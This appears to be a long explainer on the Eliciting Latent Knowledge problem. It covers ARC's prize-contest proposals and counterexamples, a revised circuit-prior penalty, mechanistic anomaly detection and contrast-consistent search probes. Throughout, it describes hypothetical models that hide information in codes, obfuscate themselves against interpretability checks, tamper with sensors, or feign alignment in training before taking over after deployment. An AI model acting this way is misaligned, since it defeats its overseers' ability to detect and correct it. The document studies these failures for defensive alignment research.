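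Krakovna, Varma and Kumar supplied their own counterexamples. The forecasting part might ask what the input was, or the two parts might develop a code. They suggested penalizing long or unpredictable answers, as well as questions and answers that a trained critic can tell apart from human ones. In a later comment on ARC's results, they claimed that such penalties address simple steganography but not the harder kind. They also conceded that the bottleneck could make the model less competitive, although they hoped a high-level summary might be enough for good predictions. That hope is the weak point in ARC's worst case. If the predictor forecasts well because it uses concepts people lack, forcing everything through human concepts must either make the forecasts worse or strongly reward the model for hiding information in its questions and answers.

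Another family of proposals also made honesty useful to the predictor. Partway through its computation, the predictor would translate its state into human terms and hand it to a helper AI that reasons well with human concepts. It would then translate the result back and finish the forecast. A human simulator would gain nothing from this, because it has to do the human reasoning itself before it can describe anything. But the predictor could also get useful work out of the helper by lying. In ARC's counterexample, the reporter describes an imaginary room that has almost nothing to do with the real one. It says that the room has a computer in the corner, and that the computer's output will decide what happens next. The helper then works out what the computer would print, which is a calculation the predictor needs.

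### Restricting what the reporter reads

The report had tried to penalise reporters for reading the end of the predictor's computation, where the footage is. Several entrants looked for other ways to exploit the difference between the activations needed to translate honestly and those needed to simulate a viewer. Some would penalise a reporter for the number of activations it reads. Others would train a reconstructor to predict the footage from the activations the reporter reads, and penalise the reporter if the reconstructor succeeds. A third idea was to give each reporter a random part of the predictor's state and hope that some parts are enough for honest translation but not for simulation.

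If the reporter can choose which activations to read in each case, the Alignment Research Center can reuse its earlier counterexample, in which a few activations sometimes determine what people will believe before any determine what is true. A reporter that must always read the same few activations avoids this counterexample but may not be able to answer at all. The predictor might keep a list of statements in an internal language, and where it stores a given fact could depend on the order in which it noticed other facts. In that case, no small, fixed set of activations would always contain the diamond's location.

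Random selection fails if the simulator needs far fewer activations than the translator. As an invented example, suppose the simulator needs 10 activations, the translator needs 1,000 different ones, and each activation has a 99% chance of being kept. About one selection in 23,000 keeps everything the translator needs. Around 90% of those also keep everything the simulator needs, so only about one selection in 240,000 would allow honesty while preventing simulation.

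Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer won a prize for a more flexible version, as did an entrant known as P. Another model would compress the predictor's state before the reporter receives it. The compressed state must contain enough information to answer a large set of questions, but training either makes it as small as possible or penalises it if a separate model can reconstruct the footage from it. An honest reporter could still answer the questions, but a dishonest one would no longer have enough information to predict exactly what the viewer will see.

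Here the breaker moves the human simulator into the compressor. The compressor works out which answers a viewer would think likely and stores a set of answers in the shortest code for those beliefs. This code is extremely efficient because it leaves out everything about the predictor's state that means nothing to people. It also reproduces the viewer's mistakes. But the most direct way to build it requires listing every possible combination of answers, and even 100 yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ of them. ARC didn't know whether a method that needs less computation would generally exist, and it conceded that compression does seem to make things harder for a bad reporter. In practice it expected the best compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others. This family of proposals is one of the hardest in the contest for the breaker to answer convincingly.

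### Continuity, interventions and gradual training

Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. A robber might, for example, block the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond. On his first attempt he takes one second to raise the screen, then half a second on the next, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames. Little has changed in the room since the ninth attempt, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers. The human simulator's answer changes abruptly, from a theft on each of the first nine attempts to a safe diamond on the tenth.

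A penalty could discourage this jump by applying to pairs of cases in which the predictor's activations are close together but the reporter's answers are far apart. It relies on nearby activations representing similar worlds, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described a predictor for which they don't. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" changes its state slightly but changes the world it describes a lot. The direct translator's answers then have to jump, and a human simulator's answers could easily be more continuous. One could train the predictor to use a smoother representation, but the world itself contains jumps. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where it is a few seconds later. ARC had not found a definition of continuity that avoided these problems.

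Abram Demski's entry came closest to experimental work on circuits, because it would test a reporter by editing the predictor. If the reporter says the diamond is on its pedestal, a program finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter say a robber has the diamond. The program then reruns the later parts of the predictor's computation and asks the reporter other questions, such as whether the pedestal is empty. A person judges whether the new answers are plausible. If the reporter's first answer came from the predictor's actual representation of the diamond, changing that representation should also change what the predictor later computes from it.

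This is easiest when each answer depends on a fixed and fairly small part of the predictor, but ARC had already argued that a predictor might not store facts in fixed places. If it doesn't, a reporter can pass the test by learning to detect it. The reporter monitors one part of the state as a signal and simulates a viewer while that signal looks normal. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded instruction, such as "suppose a robber has the diamond", and answers as a person would under that supposition. The smallest edit that changes the reporter's answer is now an edit to the signal, so the program chooses it, and all the later answers look plausible. The example is contrived, but it is the kind of failure described in the contest's rules, in which a model learns exactly what the training rewards.

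Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel proposed training a sequence of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors. The proposal only partly passes the test in the table, because it penalizes the change from one reporter to the next rather than anything in the predictor. The hope is that honesty is the simplest policy for a weak predictor and then stays easy to maintain. If the next predictor is only slightly different, adjusting the translator should be a smaller change than replacing it with a human simulator. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers are optimistic for much the same reason.

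The sequence can break when a predictor acquires a new way of predicting. It might first compute the Game of Life cell by cell and later add a method that works with gliders. It could introduce the new method gradually by averaging its forecasts with the old ones, giving the new forecasts a weight of 1% at first. The translator, however, needs a complete dictionary for the new method as soon as that method affects the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this dictionary takes 5,000 units to describe and a human simulator takes 1,000. Training will then add the simulator for the new method and keep the translator for the old one. A predictor might contain its own translation between the two methods, which the reporter could borrow. But ARC found it easy to imagine that the predictor would do better by using that capacity to improve the new method.

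### Entries that left the predictor's internals alone

Some entrants looked inside the reporter instead. A human simulator must contain a description of how people reason, so one could test a reporter by checking how easily it can be turned into a model that predicts other human behaviour. For example, a second model could try to predict people from the reporter's activations. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample was an obfuscated simulator, whose account of human reasoning is too scrambled for anyone to reuse. Cryptographers study an extreme version called indistinguishability obfuscation, which would leave outsiders little to do with a program except run it, but much weaker scrambling would be enough here. The same counterexample defeats two entries that extended the report's penalty on reporters that work with many predictors. These entries also penalised any reporter that could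 easily be changed to do so. The counterexample is a problem for interpretability more generally, because checking a network's internals can create pressure to hide what the check looks for.

The remaining entries mostly changed the data. ARC's objections were short:

- **Better evaluators.** One could train on the judgments of increasingly careful people and hope that the reporter extrapolates to the truth. It might instead learn to imitate an evaluator only somewhat more careful than those in the data, who still misses some tampering.
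- **Simulations.** In a simulated world the correct labels are known, but simulations realistic and varied enough would be very hard to build. A reporter trained on both simulated and real cases might be honest only in the simulated ones.
- **Masked inputs.** Hiding parts of the data makes it harder to guess what the labeller saw. A modified human simulator can give its best guess, knowing that people only label cases they feel sure about.
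- **Usefulness to people.** The human simulator has already seen the predicted footage, and its answers describe a world that works as people expect. A person who uses them to predict the footage will therefore do very well.
- **Agreement between reporters.** This helps only if some of the reporters are already honest.

Entries that relied on AI assistants ran into the report's argument that a simulator can imitate people who have those assistants.

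The Alignment Research Center had already answered proposals about sensors at greater length in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which discusses ideas from David Dalrymple (known as Davidad), Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell. Dalrymple, Kumar and Maxwell later received retroactive prizes of $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000, and Yonadav Shavit received $1,000.

One of these ideas is to keep some sensors out of the predictor's training and show them only to the labellers. But the human simulator could infer where the extra sensors probably are and predict their readings too. Another is to train a model to predict what any described sensor would show, whether or not the sensor exists. That model is trained only on descriptions of real sensors, so if someone describes an imaginary one, it may infer that something strange has happened to its data. Sensors may not be enough in any case,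 because tiny machines could replace everything in the room with copies. If a person broke an egg to check, the machines could imitate the crack and produce a yolk.

An AI could also design experiments to expose tampering, for example by helping the owner build an X-ray machine. But an experiment can itself tamper with something and produce evidence of tampering where there was none. One might therefore call a state suspicious only if a short experiment reveals a problem. ARC imagines an AI that needs N steps to undo 10N + 100 steps of tampering. A simple attempt at tampering takes 200 steps and the AI can undo it in 10, so the test catches it. But undoing 3,100 steps of tampering takes 300 steps, longer than a simple attempt takes from scratch, so the most heavily tampered states can look safer than a normal one.

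The last idea was to look for similarities between hidden tampering and visible tampering. ARC's counterexample was an AI whose actions can't be changed one at a time. Its first action installs a device that cuts its power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code it chose in advance. Changing action 34,279 to make the tampering visible would only stop the AI, so the comparison would reveal nothing.

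ARC claimed only that these failures are possible, and thought nobody had expected the sensor proposals to survive every counterexample. Several of the proposals might still be worth using to protect a real vault.

### A better circuit prior

After the contest, Evan Hubinger and Kate Woolverton went back to the report's own penalties because they had found none of the entries particularly more compelling. They start from a circuit prior, a preference for reporters that need few logic gates, the basic operations of digital computation. This prior resembles the report's penalty on computation time, because a longer computation takes more gates. They combine it with a consistency check, although they expect a human simulator to pass that check by giving consistent but made-up answers to the questions people can't answer.

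Hubinger and Woolverton's main contribution is a repair to the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors. The report's formula subtracts the size of the smallest predictor that works with the reporter from the size of the actual predictor. A bad reporter could evade the penalty by memorising the predictor, but they found a much simpler trick. The reporter only has to memorise the predictor's size and give nonsense answers when it reads a smaller predictor. No smaller predictor then works with it, so the two predictor sizes cancel out and the penalty is only the reporter's own size.

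They replace the subtraction with a probability. Let c(f) be the number of gates in reporter f, let M be the actual predictor, and let M′ be a predictor drawn from the circuit prior. Among reporters that fit the labels and are consistent, training should minimise:

c(f) − log₂ P(M′ = M, given that f answers the labelled questions correctly when it reads M′)

The second term is small if knowing that f works almost determines what the predictor is. A direct translator comes close to this because it has to find every answer where M stores it. Knowing a predictor's size does very little to determine what the predictor is, so the trick no longer helps.

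Suppose, for example, that the predictor has 4,000 gates, 500 of which model people, with each gate counting as one bit. The direct translator has 4,500 gates and works only with the whole predictor. The human simulator has 1,500 gates and needs only the predictor's model of people.

| Reporter | Report's penalty | Revised penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Human simulator | 5,000 | 5,000 |
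| Human simulator that checks the predictor's size | About 1,500 | About 5,000 |

Under the revised penalty, training prefers the direct translator if:

gates in the translator < gates in the simulator + gates in the part of the predictor that doesn't model people

A plain circuit prior would have required the translator to be smaller than the simulator. Here the translator can have up to 5,000 gates instead of 1,500.

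A simulator might still appear to depend on more of the predictor than it does. It could store some of the predictor's gates and fail to work without them, but each stored gate adds one gate to both the simulator and the smallest predictor it works with, so this doesn't lower its penalty. The penalty would fall if a small circuit in the simulator could verify a large part of the predictor, perhaps by checking the results of certain calculations. Hubinger and Woolverton think such a check would be hard to construct. If it were also short to describe, training could have used it to find a simpler predictor. They can't rule out such a check, but even then their penalty would give the translator an advantage equal to the size of the check.

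So the proposal improves on the report's penalty, and its argument doesn't depend on the details of the vault. It also handles large, regular predictors better than a penalty on description length would, because a circuit has to repeat a rule every time it applies it. But the predictor's size limits the advantage, and ARC's rules allowed a translation of any complexity. If the translator in the example needed 6,000 gates, training would still select the simulator. Nobody could calculate the probability for a real network either. Hubinger and Woolverton suggest starting from distillation, training a second model to reproduce the first, and leave the details for later work.

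### What a guaranteed method would imply

In *Implications of automated ontology identification*, Flint, Shimi and Miles supposed that someone had found a reliable way to read human concepts off a predictor's internals, and looked for consequences strange enough to show that no such method can exist.

They require the method to be conservative, meaning its reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no". The method must also be helpful, meaning the reporter correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set that people can label. For the vault, the easy set might contain the plans that use only one actuator. The method gets a record of every intermediate value in the predictor's computation and looks for a simple function of those values, such as whether the average of neurons 137 and 199 is high. To keep the task fair, they let the method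 assume that a suitable function exists.

Such a method can be applied repeatedly. The first reporter is always right when it answers "yes" outside the easy set, so those cases can be added to the training data. Researchers then train a new predictor, perhaps on other sensors, and use the method to find another reporter that handles at least one more case. They keep all the reporters and answer "yes" if any of them does, which is safe because every "yes" is correct. If they can always find a suitable predictor while unsolved cases remain, the process can stop only when the reporters together answer every case correctly. Flint and colleagues don't prove that the process ever reaches that point. They conclude more loosely that a method with this kind of guarantee would generalise either not at all or very far.

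They find the second possibility puzzling because people don't extend their concepts on the basis of facts alone. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots until a very experienced foreign pilot arrived without a local licence. They could reasonably classify him in more than one way, depending on what they wanted the distinction for. To extend human concepts correctly to very unfamiliar situations, a reporter would seem to need similar information about what people value. The training data contain only answers to factual questions, so it isn't clear where the reporter would get that information.

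Readers objected that the argument begins with questions that have definite answers but ends with cases in which the meaning of the question is in doubt. If those cases count, the assumption that a suitable predictor can always be found is already implausible, so the strange conclusions that follow are unsurprising. A reporter could call such cases ambiguous, and a planner could avoid them by choosing plans in which the diamond is plainly safe.

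One of the writers replied that knowing where to stop also requires knowing what people value. Suppose surgery turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog will starve because its body can't use any food on Earth. Someone who knows nothing about the handedness of molecules would examine the dog and call it healthy. A reporter would need to know that mirroring matters for dogs but not for diamonds, and people can't list every such exception in advance.

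In the vault case, the objection is the stronger of the two. ARC asked only for correct answers to plain questions, and in many cases the diamond is plainly gone although no person could tell. The reply does show that a method must also learn where the plain cases end. This matters most for a method that must never be wrong, since even a small error rate adds up over many rounds. If each round had an independent 99% chance of adding no mistakes, 100 rounds would all succeed only about 37% of the time. Flint and colleagues suspect that a considerably weaker guarantee would lead to the same puzzle, but they have no formal impossibility result. Their argument also doesn't count against a method that works for a few rounds and then finds nothing more to read in the predictor, which might be all the vault's owner needs.

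## Mechanistic anomaly detection as ARC's next plan, November 2022

Most of the prize entries tried to train a reporter that would put the predictor's knowledge into human terms. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (25 November 2022), an informal account of joint work with Mark Xu, Christiano described a plan that could protect the vault without such a reporter. The plan grew out of ARC's favourite idea from the 2021 report, which was to examine why a reporter is consistent. ARC had moved almost all of its research to that idea in the year after the report.

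In July 2023, Xu explained the plan's name to Filan, the host of AXRP, using the example of a factory whose staff can't define a bad widget but know that the average widget is good. In ordinary anomaly detection, the staff measure every widget and discard any that is far from the average on two or more measurements. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to how a model arrives at its output. It flags an input, even an ordinary-looking one, when the model's output on it arises for a different reason than it did on trusted data. It doesn't flag a strange input that the model handles in the usual way.

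### From trusted footage to an alarm

The owner starts by collecting situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. The predictor has to forecast these reasonably well, so it will often predict footage of an undisturbed diamond. That footage is a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels form an image of a diamond, several cameras show it from angles that agree, and it barely changes from one frame to the next. A predictor would almost never produce this pattern by chance, so there should be a reason it does, which ARC calls π.

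Christiano wants an explanation that starts from the network's weights (its learned parameters) and the kind of inputs in the trusted data, and shows how they lead to the footage. Another possible explanation is that training rewarded the predictor for matching reality, and real diamonds tend to stay put. He sets this aside because once training has fixed the weights, they determine what the network does, whatever its history. The explanation he wants would differ between predictors. A simple predictor might treat a diamond as a basic object and assume that it persists. A predictor that simulates physics might have no such object, and the footage would follow from light reflecting off atoms that stay in a stable arrangement.

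Christiano didn't expect anyone to prove, from the weights of such a simulation, that a diamond in the room now would probably be there later. He hoped for something weaker, such as a heuristic argument, which is a formal explanation that further considerations can overturn. ARC was still trying to define the concept.

The owner then considers a new plan, and the predictor forecasts footage in which the diamond looks safe. A program checks whether π still accounts for the footage, and flags the plan if it doesn't. Suppose π is the explanation about light and atoms. If nobody touches the diamond, π accounts for the footage. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage stays the same, but only because he copied the diamond's appearance. If he tampers with the camera, it no longer records light from the diamond.

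Christiano even considers a replica with every atom in the same position as in the original. Normally the atoms stay in place because they withstand small disturbances. Here a huge disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement, so π fails again. If the diamond still appeared on camera for entirely normal reasons after a robber's visit, Christiano thinks it plausible to say that the robber had not stolen it.

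In the general version, let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output on input x, such as whether the diamond looks safe, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted data. For a new input x*, ARC wants to know how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that make f vary on the trusted data, and how much comes from new ones.

### Why this asks less than ELK

Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't require mapping the AI's concepts to human ones, which the Alignment Research Center had called the core difficulty of ELK. A program compares one run of the predictor with an explanation of its earlier runs. Both are in the predictor's own terms, so nobody has to find out which part of π concerns diamonds. People contribute their judgment by vouching for the trusted data.

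The plan also treats competing explanations differently from competing reporters. Several explanations may fit the trusted data, just as several reporters fit the labels, and some may also cover tampering. Christiano, writing as paulfchristiano (2022) in the comments on the AI Alignment Forum, pointed out that these do no harm as long as another explanation covers the trusted data but not the tampered input. ARC's test flags an input if any plausible explanation of the trusted data fails to cover it, which also leads to false alarms.

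Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, arrives at the same method from mechanistic interpretability. A small predictor might first compute which of three things will happen: the diamond stays, a thief takes it in full view, or a thief takes it behind a screen that shows a diamond. It would then compute the picture, which is the same in the first and third cases. A researcher who studies this predictor only on inputs without tampering learns what some parts do but leaves the others unexplained, because they never matter on those inputs.

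On ordinary inputs, she can explain the value of each part she understands using the parts that feed into it. When there is tampering, an unexplained part affects the result and her explanation fails somewhere, so she can detect the tampering without understanding how it works. Jenner observes that she never used her labels for the parts. She only needed to know which parts matter on trusted data and how they depend on one another, and a program could learn this without making anything readable to humans.

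Mechanistic anomaly detection is easier than interpretability but less informative. An alarm doesn't show what went wrong or where the diamond is now. A reader of Jenner's post asked whether a search for circuits might return the human simulator. Jenner agreed the method needs something more for cases people can't check, and thought interpretability might supply it. If people can check a wide enough range of cases with enough effort, they may be able to treat everything unfamiliar as suspicious.

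### What ARC carried over from the 2021 report

ARC presented its post as a follow-up to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, and its expectations about explanations resemble the standards it set in that report. ARC states some of these connections, and the others are inferences from the texts.

The explanations don't have to be readable by people. Christiano told commenters that he doesn't expect the explanations to describe anything in terms of human models. He was willing to assume that the AI's model is as mismatched and strange as possible, as long as it predicts footage of stable diamonds. A likely reason is ARC's argument, repeated in its prize announcement, that gradient descent can outdo human science with a similar amount of compute. If that is right, a method that required readable explanations could fail on the predictors ARC worries about most.

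That connection is an inference, since the November post doesn't cite the argument. ARC comes closer to stating it in *Finding gliders in the game of life*. The scientists in that example could understand their explanation by reading it, but ARC wasn't sure this would work for networks with trillions of parameters, and wanted a fully automatic check instead.

The limit on computation is more clearly an inference. The November post doesn't extend ARC's demand for competitiveness to the search for explanations, but the plan needs some limit, because a program could "explain" any behaviour by running the model on every possible input. ARC thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible. It compared its own search methods with gradient descent and found that where those methods failed, gradient descent also seemed unable to learn the direct translator, even from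 correct labels. Every approach to ELK might fail in such cases, so they would not be evidence against this one in particular.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, suspected that the detector would be a second AI, which might then need a third AI to check it. Christiano replied that finding an explanation and then finding a part of it that fails on the new input are both problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. An AI could therefore do the searching without anyone having to trust its judgment.

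Even with an explanation of a result, telling apart two reasons for it might take too much computation. Christiano's example is a test for prime numbers. If n is prime, then xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number x. Some rare composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every x, and the smallest is 561. Primes and Carmichael numbers pass the test for different reasons, and mathematicians can distinguish them efficiently. Christiano knew of no case with two clearly distinct mechanisms that an efficient randomised program couldn't separate. But he had no general argument that such a program always exists, and he asked readers for counterexamples.

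ARC said it was still aiming for the worst-case standard that Christiano and colleagues had set in 2021, and Christiano told commenters that he was open to counterexamples with incredibly strange systems. The standard also helps explain why ARC changed its plan, since Christiano said that penalties on reporters had relied more on some contingency. ARC had tried simple options first because they required no new philosophy or complicated machinery, but it was now trying to define what it means for something to happen for the typical reason.

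Christiano also welcomed practical methods that would work only on realistic networks. Jenner and his collaborators took up this practical work in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, without looking for a principled definition of a reason. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, a 2026 conference paper, uses another working definition, based on how well trusted samples can explain the model's output.

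### When the diamond looks safe for several reasons

A messy network's output will rarely have a single cause. Even if the trusted data contain no tampering, the predictor may have assigned tampering a small probability on those inputs, so a complete explanation of its forecasts would include tampering. The program then needs a way to leave tampering out, even though nobody can specify which part of the explanation to remove.

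ARC first considers a simple case in which the diamond can look safe for N separate reasons, and reason k has probability pₖ on the trusted data. The owner doesn't know which reasons are bad. If she has prepared the data carefully, however, she may know that the bad ones make up at most a small share ε of the total. ARC calls a set of reasons S "plausibly good" if

sum of pₖ over the reasons in S ≥ (1 − ε) × (p₁ + … + p_N)

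For a new input, the program searches for the plausibly good set that explains the least of the predicted footage. If that set doesn't explain the footage, the owner assumes the diamond looks safe for an abnormal reason.

In this simple case, the test catches all tampering. The set of all truly good reasons is plausibly good, because the bad ones make up no more than ε. That set can't explain tampered footage, so the program flags the footage even though nobody has identified the set.

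If a single reason k is responsible for the new footage, the test comes down to a comparison. The largest set without k contains all the other reasons, so the program flags the input exactly when

pₖ ≤ ε × (p₁ + … + p_N)

In this example, ε is 0.01%, and the owner could have collected either of two trusted datasets, one with almost no attempted robberies and one with many. The shares are invented.

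| Why the diamond looks safe | Share with few robberies | Result | Share with many robberies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 99.998% | Passes | 94.999% | Passes |
| A clever defence stops a robber | 0.001% | Flagged: false alarm | 5% | Passes |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.001% | Flagged | 0.001% | Flagged |

Real explanations won't divide into separate terms like this. ARC therefore proposes to find one explanation π and consider its "sub-explanations", which use only some of its mechanisms. A sub-explanation is plausibly good if it still accounts for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted data.

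The test can raise false alarms even on ordinary inputs. Suppose ε is one in a billion, and a billion equally important mechanisms in the predictor make objects stay in place on camera. Each has a share of exactly ε, so the program would flag every one of them. ARC expects such failures to be manageable. The owner could use a smaller ε if her data are clean enough. She could also ask for many plans whose reasons are distributed as they are in the trusted data, because a sub-explanation that drops one mechanism in a billion would still account for almost all of those plans.

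A more awkward problem arises if the program can divide an explanation in any way. ARC describes it with gliders, but it could also arise in the vault. Suppose the new footage shows a fly on the pedestal, which is rare in the trusted data. The program could split π into one argument for cases with a fly and another for cases without. If it keeps only the second, that argument still explains nearly all the trusted data, but not the new footage. Every input has some rare property, so the program would flag every input as anomalous.

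ARC hoped to prevent this through the structure of explanations. An argument that assumes there is no fly but never uses the assumption might still count as covering the new footage. Alternatively, the program could start from an explanation that never mentions flies and use only parts of it. A preference for the simplest explanation, ARC's original hope, might also work, but ARC didn't think it always would.

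### False alarms on harmless novelty

ARC considers the false alarm in the table much more serious. If the trusted data contains no attempted thefts, then part of the normal reason the diamond looks safe is that nobody tried to steal it. The program may therefore flag a clever new defence as readily as a fake diamond. An owner who rejects every flagged plan would then be unable to stop the first robber.

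Xu told Filan that he divides the problem into two halves. In the easier half, new inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones. Researchers can whitelist the mechanisms they have seen, flag and inspect any others, and add the harmless ones to the list. If they have a million trusted examples, Xu expects a false-alarm rate on the order of one in a million.

Filan objected that a rare event may call for a new response. He imagined an AI journalist reporting on that summer's 24-hour mutiny in Russia after seeing nothing similar in its first million examples. Xu replied that the journalist could cover it in the usual way, just as a program that has learned to add can handle larger numbers than it has seen, whereas making up the story would be a new mechanism. This seems right for the journalist, but it depends on what counts as the same mechanism, and Xu admitted his answer was vague.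 He would like to flag any value that stayed constant during training and then changes, but that rule could also flag a model for noticing that the year is 2024.

In the harder half, the AI has to do something unprecedented. Xu imagines a meteor it must deflect, and Filan imagines a devil who threatens the diamond unless the AI beats him at chess. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, thought the typical important case is like this. Vaniver argued that a drug for a cancer nobody has cured can't work "for the normal reason", because there are no earlier successes. Christiano answered that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but can stay healthy for a different one. Similarly, Xu wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason and to be in the room for any reason.

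To separate these, ARC proposes using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In Xu's version, the diamond is present half the time, so each sensor shows a diamond half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would show a diamond 25% of the time, but on the trusted data they do so 50% of the time because the diamond affects both. Both sensors might fail at once in one case in a thousand or a million. An explanation can leave out such coincidences and still account for 99.9% of the variation in the model's behaviour on the trusted data.

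For a new plan, the program considers only explanations that cover nearly all of the trusted data and also cover, separately, the camera's reading and the plate's reading on the new input. It flags the plan if any of these explanations fails to account for the two readings occurring together.

A new defence should pass this test. An explanation of either sensor's reading has to include the fact that the defence keeps the diamond safe. To explain the trusted data, it must already include the fact that a safe diamond makes the sensors agree, so it accounts for both readings together. If a plan tampers with the sensors, the explanation can include the effect on each sensor but omit the effect on their agreement, because tampering's effect on agreement hardly ever mattered on the trusted data. The program therefore flags the plan.

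Xu illustrates this with five levers that cost $1 each to flip. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, and the last two each switch on a different sensor. The cheapest way to make both sensors show a diamond is to flip the last two levers, for $2. If the owner also requires the plan to pass the test, the cheapest option is to build the wall, for $3.

The test relies on explaining the camera reading and the plate reading without explaining their combination. Xu acknowledged that this sounds absurd, and ARC's definition of an explanation would have to allow it. Filan also pointed out that if an AI is good at getting what it wants, "the AI wanted both sensors to show a diamond" seems to explain both readings and their agreement. Xu replied that an explanation must describe in detail how the plan affects each sensor, but he wasn't sure how accurate that answer was. ARC had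 mostly put the two-sensor idea aside until it understood explanations better, so it had only a sketch of how to avoid false alarms on new defences.

A detector with this flaw could still be useful. Christiano noted that an AI might carry out plans that no person could understand and still not set off an alarm, as long as the diamond still appears on camera for the same reason.

### A model that waits for deployment

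ARC's other main application is deceptive alignment, where false alarms caused by novelty may matter less. Christiano imagines a model that is trained to predict videos but wants to maximise the number of paperclips. In training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. After deployment, it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion that would lead to more paperclips.

Both kinds of answer may come from the same parts of the network, but during training the answers vary because the model's beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. After deployment, they vary with its strategy. A detector that picked up this difference would let people shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged case. ARC acknowledges that this may not be enough in some high-stakes situations, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or people might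 be unable to judge the flagged case correctly.

Vikrant Varma objected that deceptive reasoning also causes the model's good behaviour in training, so it would be part of the normal explanation. Christiano replied that, in training, the model always reaches the same answer when it considers whether to tell the truth or turn on people. An explanation can replace that deliberation with the constant answer "tell the truth" and still account for the model's behaviour on the trusted data. That explanation fails on the first input where the model decides to lie, so the method flags that input.

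Xu gave Filan a similar answer about a model that plans to take over on day 50. Suppose people train it only up to day 40 and then use it until day 60. The explanation of its good behaviour relies on the check "is it before day 50?" always returning yes. On day 50 that premise becomes false, and the program can raise the alarm without predicting what the model will do next. But the same rule could flag a model for detecting that a new year has begun.

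### Whether the model's normal reason is the right one

Ramana Kumar questioned whether the predictor's normal reason for predicting a diamond has to match the reason people care about. People would say the footage shows a diamond because the diamond is there and the camera works. The explanation π instead describes circuits in the predictor, and circuits that seem to represent a persisting object might behave that way only on the trusted data. On some new input, the same circuits might predict footage of a safe diamond even though the real one is gone, and π would still apply. Varma suggested the example of a predictor whose alien notion of object permanence is exploited by a very capable robber.

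This is another form of ontology mismatch, and it would be a serious problem because the detector would miss the theft. Christiano tentatively believed that it couldn't happen. He asked what would keep the diamond on camera in such a case, and what circuit could account for both that event and an undisturbed diamond. If the predictor merely forecast the wrong footage, people could train it on the new data. He had found no working example and was keen to see one, but he had no proof that none exists.

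Kumar argued that the approach was unfalsifiable, because a counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is gone while the normal explanation for the footage still applies. But if the predictor knows this, the normal explanation no longer applies, so ARC might have solved the problem just by defining "knows" in a convenient way. Christiano replied that people could still look for a model that intuitively knows about a difference that no heuristic argument captures. They could also avoid the word "knows" and look for a trained model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors for reasons that no heuristic argument can distinguish from the normal ones. Once ARC had a working method, researchers could also test it on real examples of tampering.

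This answers the charge of unfalsifiability, but nobody could run those tests in 2022 because ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation. The plan avoids having to translate the predictor's concepts, but it depends entirely on explanations that ARC could neither define precisely nor find automatically. Christiano thought that if the approach failed, the most likely cause would be a failure to define explanations or to find them. Xu told Filan that the plan would most likely come to nothing. He gave a one in seven chance that everything would work out roughly as ARC hoped within about five years.

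Christiano recommended that experimenters work on anomaly detection rather than directly on ELK, because existing models presented hard cases of anomaly detection but not of ELK. For example, a language model may write a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may make this error because it doesn't know the answer, or because it predicts that the character doesn't. A detector given many examples of the first kind of error should be able to recognise the second.

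## Tests of reading knowledge from the activations of language models

Christiano thought the language models of 2022 presented easy cases of ELK but no hard ones. For example, a language model may repeat a common misconception even though its activations contain the right answer. Researchers can study such cases because they already know the right answer. At first they mostly trained probes, small classifiers that read one property from the activations. By 2026 they were also training language models to describe activations in words.

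### Finding answers without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid the human labels that ARC's reporters depended on. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), searches the activations for a property that behaves like truth, in that it can't hold for both a statement and its negation. CCS is a simple method related to ARC's consistency penalty.

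For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", a program writes the question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It runs the language model on both texts and records the activations. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, the program subtracts the average activations for "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. The probe then takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the statement is true. Call this number p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training looks for the weights that minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

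[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. Some invented values show how the terms work together.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
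| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

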